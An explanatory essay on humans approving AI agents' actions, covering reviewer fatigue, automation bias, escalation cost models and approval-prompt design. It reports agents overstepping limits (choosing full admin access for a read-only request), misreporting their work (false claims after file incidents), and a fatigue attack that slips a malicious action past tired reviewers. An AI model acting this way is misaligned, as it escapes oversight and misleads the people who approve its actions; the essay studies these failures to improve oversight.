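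Raising the stakes for the reviewer helps only to a limited extent. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards could improve the detection of rare targets, especially when some targets earned larger rewards than others, but when the rarer targets carried the larger rewards, rarity had the stronger effect. At an approval gate, a programmer who needlessly refuses an action also loses time immediately, whereas an employer or a customer may bear most of the damage from a bad action.

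### Seeing the same warning again

People also respond less to things that keep recurring without consequence, which psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed computer security warnings to people in a brain scanner. Activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. When the warnings changed their appearance, activity fell more slowly.

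A weaker brain response doesn't necessarily lead to a bad decision, so we also need studies of behaviour. Older versions of Android, Google's phone software, listed the permissions an app wanted before the user installed it. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, found that only 17% of participants paid attention to this list during installation. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Repetition therefore can't fully explain the inattention, since people have little reason to read a list they don't understand.

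People do heed many warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) examined more than 25 million warnings that Chrome and Firefox had shown to real users. Chrome users continued past about 25% of the warnings about malicious software and phishing, and Firefox users past about 10%. For warnings about a website's security certificate, which often have harmless causes, the figures were about 70% in Chrome and 33% in Firefox. Such large differences suggest that people respond to a warning's content, its appearance and how often it has been wrong.

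Permission prompts are probably more vulnerable to habituation than browser warnings. A browser shows a warning because it has detected something suspicious, whereas an agent's software shows most prompts because the action belongs to a class, such as shell commands, that needs approval. Seeing a prompt therefore gives the user almost no information about the danger. Habituation should reduce scrutiny as the number of similar prompts grows, however long they take to arrive, and the habit should carry over between sessions. A prompt that looks different should get more attention, at least at first.

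More agents mean more prompts to review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than people can review their actions. The paper offers no measurements of its own, but it warns that reviewers may have stopped checking long before a visible failure reveals that they have.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

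Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without seeking or weighing contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, where people carried out a simulated flight task with or without a computer aid. The aid was reliable but not perfect, and people who had it did worse at monitoring than those who didn't. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice when other instruments, which they knew to be accurate, contradicted it.

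Users can make both kinds of error at an approval gate. They may assume that the agent would have mentioned any danger, or approve a bad action because the agent proposed it. The people in the experiment had accurate instruments to check against, but a user may have nothing to check the proposed action against except the agent's own description of it.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) linked automation bias to complacency (checking a machine too little because it seems reliable) and argued that both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency appears mainly when people have other tasks to do. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and neither goes away with simple practice. The low catch rate of Anthropic's testers, who were busy coding, fits this pattern.

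Some of this trust is reasonable. If an agent's last 200 commands were fine, checking the next one in depth will probably waste time. But success on ordinary commands is weak evidence of how the agent will behave in an unusual situation, where an error is more likely. If reviewers are prone to automation bias, their scrutiny should depend on the agent's record and on how busy they are. A visible failure should restore some scrutiny, as the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues tentatively suggested, though perhaps not for long.

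### Losing track of the work, and the skill to do it

"Ironies of Automation" (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines what happens to industrial plant operators when machines take over most of the work. The operators must still watch for failures and step in when they occur. But better automation leaves them less prepared for these rare emergencies, because they get less practice at running the plant and know less about its current state when they haven't been running it. Bainbridge also cited Mackworth's research to argue that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that rarely changes.

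In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with different amounts of help from a computer system, which then failed. After the failure, people who had relied on full automation made decisions more slowly than those who had done the task by hand. They also had poorer situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The loss of awareness was smaller among people who had kept some control. Endsley and Kiris attributed this loss, known as being out of the loop, to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving the machine's answer.

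A reviewer who reads every prompt can still miss a danger if recognizing it takes knowledge the prompt doesn't contain. For example, an agent might propose to delete old branches from a shared server. Someone who had listed the branches themselves might remember that two of them belonged to a colleague, but a reviewer who had only approved the agent's earlier steps would see a command and a pattern, and rereading the prompt wouldn't tell them whose branches they were.

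Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight needs attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work. People maintain these abilities by doing the work themselves, and approving an agent's steps gives them little practice. As agents become more capable, supervisors therefore become less able to catch the agents' mistakes. Beginners may never acquire the skill.

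Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies use people's approval to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. Such summaries and plans would make careful review harder, and later approvals would be even less reliable as a measure of quality.

Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, which reviews other research and makes an argument but reports no new experiment. The studies they cite found that people rely too heavily on AI systems, and that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. One study recorded less connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues call that result initial evidence, and writing an essay is quite different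 from supervising an agent. None of this work, as they describe it, measures how well the same people catch bad actions before and after months of overseeing agents. They present the feedback loop as a risk, not as an observed effect.

The paper's slogan also combines the claim that people lose skill when they hand work over with the claim that checking the work harms them too. Most of the paper's evidence concerns the first claim, and programmers who stop writing code may lose skill whether or not they approve an agent's commands. The paper has much less evidence that checking itself does harm, beyond making people tired or inattentive for a while.

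The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. Programming skill made a large difference, so losing it would probably weaken oversight. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect, but a study of 36 people, each tested once, could easily miss a gradual decline.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent's user must authorise actions and keep track of a plan. They also say that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. These are good reasons to think that overseeing agents is hard, but they don't show that people get worse at it. Only a study that tests the same reviewers repeatedly could settle that.

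### Which explanations fit the agent studies?

In Anthropic's experiment, several things that could lower the catch rate increased together. As a session goes on, time passes, similar prompts pile up, the user learns that danger is rare, the agent builds a record of success, and the user loses track of what it has done. Of the possible causes, only loss of skill is too slow to matter within one session. A post on hyrax.dev calls the falling catch rate "approval fatigue in precise quantitative form", but the experiment doesn't separate fatigue from the other causes.

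The explanations do differ in what should make the catch rate fall and what should restore it.

| Explanation | The catch rate should fall with | It should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Time at the screen | The reviewer rests |
| Rarity | A smaller share of bad actions | Bad actions become more common |
| Habituation | The number of similar prompts | The prompts look different |
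| Automation bias | The agent's successes and the reviewer's other work | The agent visibly fails |
| Loss of situation awareness | The amount of work the agent has done alone | The reviewer catches up on the task |
| Loss of skill | Months without doing the work | The reviewer practises |

The post on hyrax.dev also reports that the automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat through the session, so the late commands probably weren't harder to recognise. The early results are more telling, because testers already approved about 83% of the dangerous commands before fatigue or boredom had much time to build up. Habits from earlier work, expecting nothing bad to happen, being distracted by the coding task and having nothing to lose could all have affected them from the first prompt.

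A catch rate alone also can't show whether reviewers applied a strict criterion or didn't read the prompts. In the model above, a reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 who catches 13.6% of bad actions refuses only about 1 in 1,000 harmless actions, while someone who reaches the same catch rate by refusing at random refuses 136 in 1,000. Without the testers' false alarm rate, nobody can tell which of these they were closer to.

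Yu and colleagues found that reviewers became more approving over seven months. Habituation, growing trust, loss of skill or better code could explain this, but a decline in vigilance within a single sitting can't. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan, people missed many bad actions. Rarity and fatigue can hardly explain this, because the bad actions were common and the experiments were short.

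Some misses happen because people lack the right information. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish how well people think they are overseeing an agent, how much checking they do, and whether that checking could reveal the error. Even diligent checking can fail if the prompt leaves out what the reviewer needs. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, a scalex.dev report by the makers of a browser game about approving agents' commands, says that players disputed several of the prompts. One command read a user's shell configuration file. This is harmless for many people, but it exposes the passwords of anyone who keeps them there, and the prompt didn't show whether the file contained any.

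To separate the effect of rarity from those of habituation and tiredness, researchers would need to give several groups the same number of prompts over the same time and vary only the share of bad actions. They would also need to count the harmless actions each group refused. None of the agent experiments described so far has done this.

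## Which actions should go to a person, and how many?

Every permission prompt takes some of the reviewer's time and, if the research on attention applies, may also make them less careful with later prompts. Designers of an approval gate therefore have to decide which actions a person should review. A short calculation is enough to decide this for a single action, but for a long stream of actions, the calculation also has to include the effect of each request on later ones.

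### When is one review worth its cost?

Let *p* be the chance that an action is bad and *H* the harm it does if it is bad. If the software runs the action without asking a person, the expected loss is *pH*.

Sending the action to a person replaces that loss with three smaller ones. The review costs *c* in time and interruption. If the reviewer catches a share *d* of bad actions, an expected harm of *p*(1 − *d*)*H* still gets through. The reviewer also refuses a share *f* of acceptable actions, and each wrong refusal costs *b* in delay and repeated work, which adds (1 − *p*)*fb*. (In the earlier formulas, *b* was the base rate and *c* the catch rate. Here they are both costs.)

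Review is worthwhile if these three losses add up to less than *pH*:

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*fb* < *pH*.

Subtracting *p*(1 − *d*)*H* from both sides gives

*pdH* > *c* + (1 − *p*)*fb*.

The left side is the harm that the review prevents on average, and the right side is what the review costs.

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is bad, a bad action does $10,000 of damage, and a 30-second review costs $0.50, at $60 an hour for the reviewer. Ignoring wrong refusals for now, a review at the 13.6% catch rate of Anthropic's testers prevents 0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $1.36 of harm on average, for a net gain of $0.86. At 5%, the testers' rate late in a session, it prevents $0.50 of harm and breaks even.

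Wrong refusals can cancel a gain of 86 cents. If the reviewer refuses 3% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes $10 of work, review costs 30 cents more. The gain disappears when each refusal wastes about $29.

If reviewers never refuse a good action, the break-even chance of a bad action is *c*/(*dH*). The table shows this chance for a $0.50 review at two catch rates, that of Anthropic's testers and the best one in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

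| Harm from a bad action | Review pays above this chance, at a 13.6% catch rate | At a 76% catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 15 |
| $100 | 1 in 27 | 1 in 150 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 270 | 1 in 1,500 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 15,000 |
| $1 million | 1 in 270,000 | 1 in 1.5 million |

Overwriting a scratch file by mistake does perhaps $10 of harm, so having a person review these overwrites makes sense only if the agent gets at least a third of them wrong. A command that could destroy a company's main database deserves a review even if it is almost certainly fine.

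The software can also block an action without asking anyone, which costs *b* whenever the action was harmless. This option matters more when reviewers miss many bad actions. Suppose a bad action does $10,000 of harm, blocking a harmless one costs $10, and the reviewer catches 13.6% of bad actions and never refuses a good one. Asking is then the cheapest choice only if the chance of a bad action is between about 1 in 2,700 and 1 in 900. Below that range, the software should let the action run. Above it, the reviewer would let through so much harm that blocking costs less. With a 76% catch rate, the range widens to between about 1 in 15,000 and 1 in 250. When reviewers are weak, the software should therefore block the most suspicious actions, even though these are the ones designers most like to send to a person.

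Review can be a large part of the cost of running an agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by an executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The model's processing made up 20 to 25%. These figures are second-hand and cover one kind of agent, and the split will differ for other work.

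Designers rarely know *p* or *H* precisely. The rule is still useful for ranking actions, because the difference between $10 and $1 million of harm outweighs most errors in the other numbers.

### What makes an action worth asking about

Anthropic graded flagged sessions on two scales that roughly match *H* and *p*, one for harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The harm scale ran from 0, for an action within the user's own workspace that they could fully reverse, to 10, for irreversible harm across a whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

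An action does more harm when nobody can undo it, when its effects reach beyond the user's own files, and when it puts someone else's property at risk. Deleting a colleague's branch from a shared server is worse than deleting the user's own unfinished work, because the user knows what their own work was worth and the colleague had no say in the deletion. An action is more likely to be bad when the user's authorisation for it is weak. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, which was far more access than the request covered.

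Software practitioners seem to use similar criteria. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 107 people answered questions about permissions. About 77% said they check more carefully when a request is to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment, where mistakes can't spread. Two-thirds were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task. These habits are self-reported, and people may be more careful in a questionnaire than at work.

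The type of command is only a rough guide to these criteria. Pushing code to the team's private project is routine, but the same command aimed at a public project could publish company secrets. Requiring approval for every push would send the reviewer many harmless requests, while requiring it for none would let the leak through. To distinguish the two cases, the software needs access to the destination and the user's request.

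People may also disagree about what counts as risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) collected 125 actions by coding agents and labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. Turan chose many hard cases, including disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. Three simulated reviewers, language models told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, then labelled the same actions. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer labelled 87 actions as safe, and the cautious one only 45.

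Turan gave the models different attitudes to risk, so some disagreement was inevitable. The figure therefore doesn't measure how much real reviewers would disagree. Still, two companies could reasonably set different thresholds for the same action, because they would lose different amounts if it went wrong.

A mistake that is easy to undo at first can take much longer to fix once the agent builds on it. A wrong date in the first step of a travel booking takes a few seconds to correct immediately, but if the agent continues, it may book flights, a hotel and a taxi around that date. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a model for choosing when to pause an agent during such a task. It balances the time each check takes against the expected time to find a mistake later, correct it and repeat the steps that followed.

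Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that were shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. People finished about 13.5% faster with the model's schedule of checks than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the earlier checks. Asking more often can therefore save time when mistakes are common and spread through later steps. The study doesn't show how often to ask about rare dangers, because the researchers built errors into the tasks, measured time instead of damage, and assumed in their model that people correctly judge the steps they check.

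### When each request weakens the next

The rule for a single action treats the catch rate *d* as fixed. If reviewers tire, *d* depends on how many requests they have already answered, so a request that is worthwhile on its own can make the whole system less safe.

Turan put this into a simple model, crediting the idea of a tiring reviewer to earlier research on when software should hand decisions to people. The reviewer catches every bad action up to a capacity of *C* requests. After that, their reliability falls by 0.02 with each further request until it reaches 0.2, where it stays. For request number *n*, reliability is

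*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*)).

With *C* = 25, reliability is 100% for the first 25 requests, 50% at the 50th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions and one of them, at a random position, is dangerous. If the reviewer sees all 100, the chance of catching the dangerous one is the reviewer's average reliability across them. The reliabilities add up to 25 for the first 25 actions, 23.6 for the next 40, and 7 for the last 35. Dividing the total of 55.6 by 100 gives a 55.6% chance.

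If a filter forwards only 25 of the 100 actions, the reviewer stays fresh and catches the dangerous action whenever the filter includes it. The filter therefore improves safety if it includes that action more than 55.6% of the time. The table also covers filters that forward more actions.

| Actions forwarded | Reviewer's average reliability | How often the filter must include the danger to match full review | How often a random filter would include it |
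|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100% | 55.6% | 25% |
| 50 | 87% | 64% | 50% |
| 75 | 67% | 82% | 75% |
| 100 | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |

A random filter does worse than full review at every size, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20% of the dangerous actions they see, while those the filter lets through get no review. In this model, fatigue alone doesn't justify asking the reviewer less often. Asking less improves safety only if the filter is good enough at identifying dangerous actions.

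In the model, each added request also makes the reviewer less reliable on later ones, which the simple cost rule ignores. For example, a reviewer is about to see their 30th request, with 20 more to follow, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10,000 of harm. The designer considers inserting a more routine request first, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of the same harm. Reviewing it prevents about $0.90 of harm and costs $0.50 in time, so the simple rule favors including it. But it also lowers the reviewer's reliability by 0.02 on each of the next 20 requests. Each has an expected harm of $10, so the total loss is $4. The extra request does more harm than good, although it would have been worth sending to a fresh reviewer.

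Turan applied the model to his 125 actions. A filter scored each action's risk, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the rest, and sent those above a threshold to the reviewer. He varied the threshold and counted the dangerous actions that got through, whether the filter or the tired reviewer missed them.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if the reviewer sees everything |
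|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Forwarding everything was worse in all three cases. But the best shares to forward are a poor guide to ordinary work, because 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking according to Turan's labels. When two-thirds of actions are dangerous, a good filter has to forward most of them. The order of the actions probably matters too. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the list, the formula would let about 52% of them through instead of 57% under full review with a capacity of 25.

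Most importantly, Turan chose the fatigue curve's slope and floor rather than measuring them, and he says the result describes a plausible model, not real people. The only comparable measurement comes from Anthropic's testers, whose catch rate after 50 or more prompts was roughly 30% of the early rate. In Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, requests 51 to 100 average 24% of the starting level. The similarity is only weak evidence for his curve, because many curves would pass near two points, and Anthropic's two points come from different people.

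The testers also started far below the 100% that Turan assumes. If fatigue reduces a lower starting rate in the same proportions, every catch rate in the example falls, but the filter still has to send the dangerous action to the reviewer 55.6% of the time to match full review. Adding breaks to the model would change the result more. Without them, a reviewer who answers 20 requests a day for a five-day week ends up as tired as one who answers 100 in an hour.

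Fatigue could also help an attacker. Turan simulated someone who hides one malicious action behind many harmless ones to tire the reviewer first. With a reviewer capacity of 25 and a strict gate that escalates 88% of routine actions, the malicious action was approved 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A gate that escalated 26% of routine actions kept the attacker's success rate at zero until about 100 harmless actions, but its advantage was gone by about 250. The looser gate helps only if it still escalates the malicious action. An attacker who can make that action look routine could get it past the gate without tiring the reviewer.

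### Several agents for one person

One person may supervise several agents at once, and their requests all draw on the same attention. Research on robots offers a formula for how many a person can handle. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined "fan-out" as the number of robots that one user can operate effectively at the same time. It depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance drops too low, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it going again:

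fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works for 12 minutes before it needs a person, who then spends 3 minutes reading its request and answering. While that agent works, the person has time to serve four others, so the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5.

That number is an upper limit, because five agents would keep the person busy every minute of the day and would have to take turns perfectly. Real requests arrive irregularly. If each of five agents independently needed attention a fifth of the time, none would need it about a third of the time, and two or more would need it at once about a quarter of the time.

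Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting to the formula, using a simulation in which one operator supervised four military drones. A drone may wait because the operator is dealing with another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. They add this waiting time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

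If each coding agent waits an average of 3 minutes for attention, the fan-out falls from 5 to 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3. In the drone simulation, including waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from lost situation awareness, when the operator didn't realise that a drone needed attention. Even when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the predicted capacity fell by 36%. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit a person to three of the coding agents above.

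Adding agents also makes each interaction longer, although the formula treats interaction time as fixed. Olsen and Goodrich point out that an operator with more robots has more to remember about what each is doing. Someone returning to a coding agent after dealing with four others has to recall the task before judging the next command.

Engineers still use such estimates. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone supervision, used fan-out to choose test fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robot learning, used tests of a single robot to estimate that ten robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. According to its appendix, these averages do not bound the number of simultaneous alerts or the waiting times.

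The formula has a more serious problem when the person's job is to catch bad actions. Fan-out measures how many machines a person can keep working, so it rises when a reviewer reads less carefully. If the reviewer in the example spends 15 seconds on each request instead of 3 minutes, fan-out rises from 5 to 49. A company that chose its staffing this way could mistake skimming for efficiency. Unlike a neglected drone, which may miss its target, an agent at an approval gate waits. Overload therefore first appears as a queue, which the reviewer can clear quickly by approving everything.

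Five agents on a 15-minute cycle produce 20 requests an hour. A reviewer with Turan's assumed capacity of 25 requests would begin to tire after an hour and a quarter and reach the bottom of the curve after three and a quarter hours, while still answering every request on time.

To prevent oversight saturation, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, with separate limits for different levels of risk. When requests exceed the limit, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Supervisors can look for early signs of saturation by tracking how long requests have been waiting, how many approvals reviewers give per hour and how long they spend on each one. The Gradient Institute would leave reversible, low-risk actions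 to automated rules and have people review those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or aimed outside the organisation. Neither the report nor the evidence so far gives a number for how many requests a person can handle.

### What users do when asked too often

Many Claude Code users avoid the prompts altogether by setting broad allow-rules or using bypass mode. Anthropic reports that the share of terminal users with a rule allowing some shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By its count, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

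The 62% includes anyone who clicked the button once for a harmless command, so it overstates how many people have given up on review. Skipping prompts can also be sensible when an agent runs in a disposable environment with no access to passwords or outside systems, because it can do little harm there and, under the cost rule, few of its actions need review. Anthropic's figures don't show how many of the unprompted sessions ran in such an environment rather than on a machine with valuable work on it.

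Some users let agents run without prompts outside disposable environments, where mistakes matter. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent run actions without prompts, often through a setting nicknamed "YOLO mode", after "you only live once". According to the paper, users did this because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. The reports don't show how risky the setting is, because they cover only cases where something went wrong.

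Others leave the prompts on but stop reading them. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 21% of respondents said they approve requests by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. One practitioner, who sometimes bypasses permissions from the start, complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something" and said this defeated the purpose of a faster tool. But 22% refused to give blanket permission and preferred a prompt each time, so a setting that leads one user to switch off review may suit another.

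How often a gate asks therefore also affects how many users leave it on. A strict gate might send every action to a person, while a selective one sends a fifth of them, including 80% of the bad ones. If reviewers were equally careful with both and nobody switched either off, the strict gate would catch more bad actions. But if users switch off the strict gate in more than a fifth of sessions and leave the selective one on, the selective gate catches more, even without any reviewer fatigue. A quarter of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, which is already above that level, although some of those users would probably turn off any gate, however rarely it asked.

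## What does a reviewer need to see?

Suppose a coding agent asks for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command runs whatever code the file contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code, so a reviewer who clicks "allow" is approving instructions they haven't seen. The request still looks routine because programmers often use files with that name to install software.

A reviewer needs to know what an action will change, but most approval gates show only the proposed action itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that, among 15 production systems that pause for approval, most ask about one command or tool call at a time.

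The `setup.py` prompt comes from one of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, which date from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 point out a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed in 105 of the reports. Users had let the agent run without prompts in 80 of them, and the prompt gave the user too little information in 31, with six reports involving both.

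OpenAI's Codex produced one uninformative prompt. The user had asked it to replace a word in a file, and Codex asked for approval of a chain of commands that checked for the file, edited it and searched the result. The commands changed only one word, and showing that change would have taken less text than showing the commands.

The reports can't show how common bad prompts are, and a better prompt might not have led to a refusal. But of the reports that described harm or a working attack, 42% involved files outside the agent's project, where a user may not think to look. Where the outcome was known, 40% of users lost at least some data permanently.

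A system can show a command's effects by running it without making its changes final. YoloFS, a file system built by the researchers who did the incident analysis, holds an agent's changes in a staging area. The user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, then keeps or discards the changes. Agents that could inspect these changes noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where a user could still reject them.

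Staging can't take back an email or a leaked password, so YoloFS requests approval before an agent reads sensitive files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that receives both a command and a report of its observed effects. Some effects are delayed, so the design also instructs the reviewer to look for anything the command has set up to run later, and not to treat a clean report as proof of safety.

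### One deletion, two prompts

To judge an action, a reviewer needs to know its exact effect, its target, whether anyone can undo it, who else it affects, and which of the user's instructions covers it. For the deletion of old branches from a team's shared server, a poor prompt might look like this:

> Run this command?
>
> `git branch -r --list 'origin/feature-*' | sed 's|origin/||' | xargs git push origin --delete`
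>
> Agent's description: Clean up old branches

The table compares it with a better prompt for the same action, using invented details.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Poor prompt | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | A command to decode | Deletes 14 branches |
| Target | The pattern `feature-*` | The 14 names, on the team's shared server |
| Can anyone undo it? | Not shown | 11 branches are already merged; 3 hold work that exists nowhere else on the server |
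| Who is affected? | Not shown | Two colleagues, who changed those 3 branches this week |
| Which instruction covers it? | The agent's own description | The user's words, "clean up old branches", which don't mention the server |

Software can get the first four answers from the server without relying on the agent. The last is harder because, although the software can quote the request word for word, the user must decide whether the request covers branches that other people use. A good approval prompt could also offer to delete only the 11 merged branches. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, already lets reviewers edit an action before approving it.

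Hossain and colleagues tested part of this design in an experiment with people. They compared four interfaces, but the earlier comparison of catch rates included only the weakest and the strongest.

| What the prompt showed | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 8% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs | 57% | 10% | 23 seconds |
| The exact inputs, the user's instruction and a full log | 68% | 13% | 39 seconds |
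| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 76% | 14% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts. The strongest interface added no new facts but showed how the existing ones were connected. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The recipient was approved and the file name looked ordinary, but the agent had built the file from raw invoice rows several steps earlier. The full log contained that step somewhere in its list, but the strongest interface showed beside the buttons that the attachment came from raw rows and would go to the auditor.

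It is uncertain whether this statement works better than the log. The adjusted estimate was about eight percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a plausible range from 20 points fewer to four points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each interface. The experiment also used correct statements, but the software meant to produce them detected only 89% of violations when Hossain and colleagues tested it. About one in nine violations would therefore reach a reviewer without a proper warning.

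A fuller prompt also costs more. Compared with the short description, the strongest interface took reviewers 17 seconds longer, which costs 28 cents at $60 an hour. Reviewers also wrongly refused about six more of every 100 acceptable actions, which adds 58 cents per action if each refusal wastes $10. But they caught 31 more of every 100 bad actions. If those rates held in ordinary work, the fuller prompt would pay for itself once an action's expected harm exceeded about $2.80, equivalent to a 1 in 1,000 chance of $2,800 in damage. The expected harm from an action that might delete colleagues' unmerged work could easily be higher.

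### Approving the action itself

Even a detailed approval prompt gives little protection if the agent writes it, or if a different action can run after the user clicks "allow". *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a remedy for each problem. In trusted rendering, software outside the agent's control writes the description from the action itself. Effect binding ensures that the action that runs is exactly the one the user approved.

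European payment rules already bind a customer's approval of a remote payment to its details. The approval code must belong to a particular amount and payee, and changing either makes the code invalid. The same idea works for agents. The agent sends its proposed call to a gateway on a separate machine. The gateway stores a standard record of the tool, its inputs and its targets, and computes a short fingerprint (a digest) that changes if any detail changes. It then shows the user a prompt, created from that record, on their phone. If the user approves, the phone signs the fingerprint, and the gateway runs the stored action once. If the agent sends back an altered version, the fingerprints don't match and the gateway refuses it.

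Many toolkits lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten toolkits and could measure binding (whether the action that runs is the one the reviewer approved) in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change between approval and execution.

Binding works best when a call fully specifies its effect, as a payment does. A fingerprint of `python3 setup.py` covers the command but not the script's contents, which could change before the command runs. The record would have to include those contents, and the reviewer would still need to know what the script does.

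Trusted rendering matters because an agent's account of its work can be wrong, either by mistake or because an attacker controls the agent. In the file incidents where the agent's reaction was known, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and another 11% made false claims about what they had done. Automation bias makes a wrong account more dangerous because a reviewer may accept it without checking.

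Kodathala and colleagues measured the benefit using simulated approvers and language models, with no human participants. One simulated approver was a program that compared everything on the screen with the user's task. Attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the agent supplied a false description, and 3% of the time with the trusted prompt. All of the successful attacks in the 3% used actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval. The researchers treat this program as an upper limit, since no person reads so reliably.

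Another approver was programmed to believe the agent's explanation whenever one appeared. The trusted prompt made no difference with that approver until the explanation was removed, which cut successful attacks from 54% to 5%. This result follows largely from how the approver was built. It illustrates what could happen if people read the friendly explanation and skip the facts, but doesn't measure how many people would.

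The 15 language models caught 30% of attacks when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the trusted prompt. They also refused 16% of harmless actions with the trusted prompt and none without it. Most of those refusals occurred because the test messages contained placeholder text, which only the trusted prompt revealed. Excluding them, the false alarm rate was about 2%. Adding the agent's explanation to the trusted prompt barely changed the models' decisions. Nobody has yet tested whether the explanation would influence people more.

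### Supervising a browser agent on manipulative pages

Sometimes the misleading information comes from the web page the agent is using. Many sites use "dark patterns", such as pre-ticked boxes or important terms that are hard to find, to push visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked people to complete tasks on pages with 16 such designs, either alone or while supervising OpenAI's Operator.

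In the paper's table, people supervising the agent avoided the manipulation more often in 10 of the 16 tasks and less often in two. In the other four, everyone avoided it in both conditions. The paper nevertheless claims that supervision improved results in 14 tasks. The largest gain was on pre-ticked boxes, where avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. Judging by the percentages, each group seems to have had only about a dozen people, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

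Supervisors often did well by being cautious. They stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the terms and conditions, even if they hadn't recognised the trick. This caution is useful, but it may be less common in daily use, because participants were watching recordings of the agent and lost little by stopping it.

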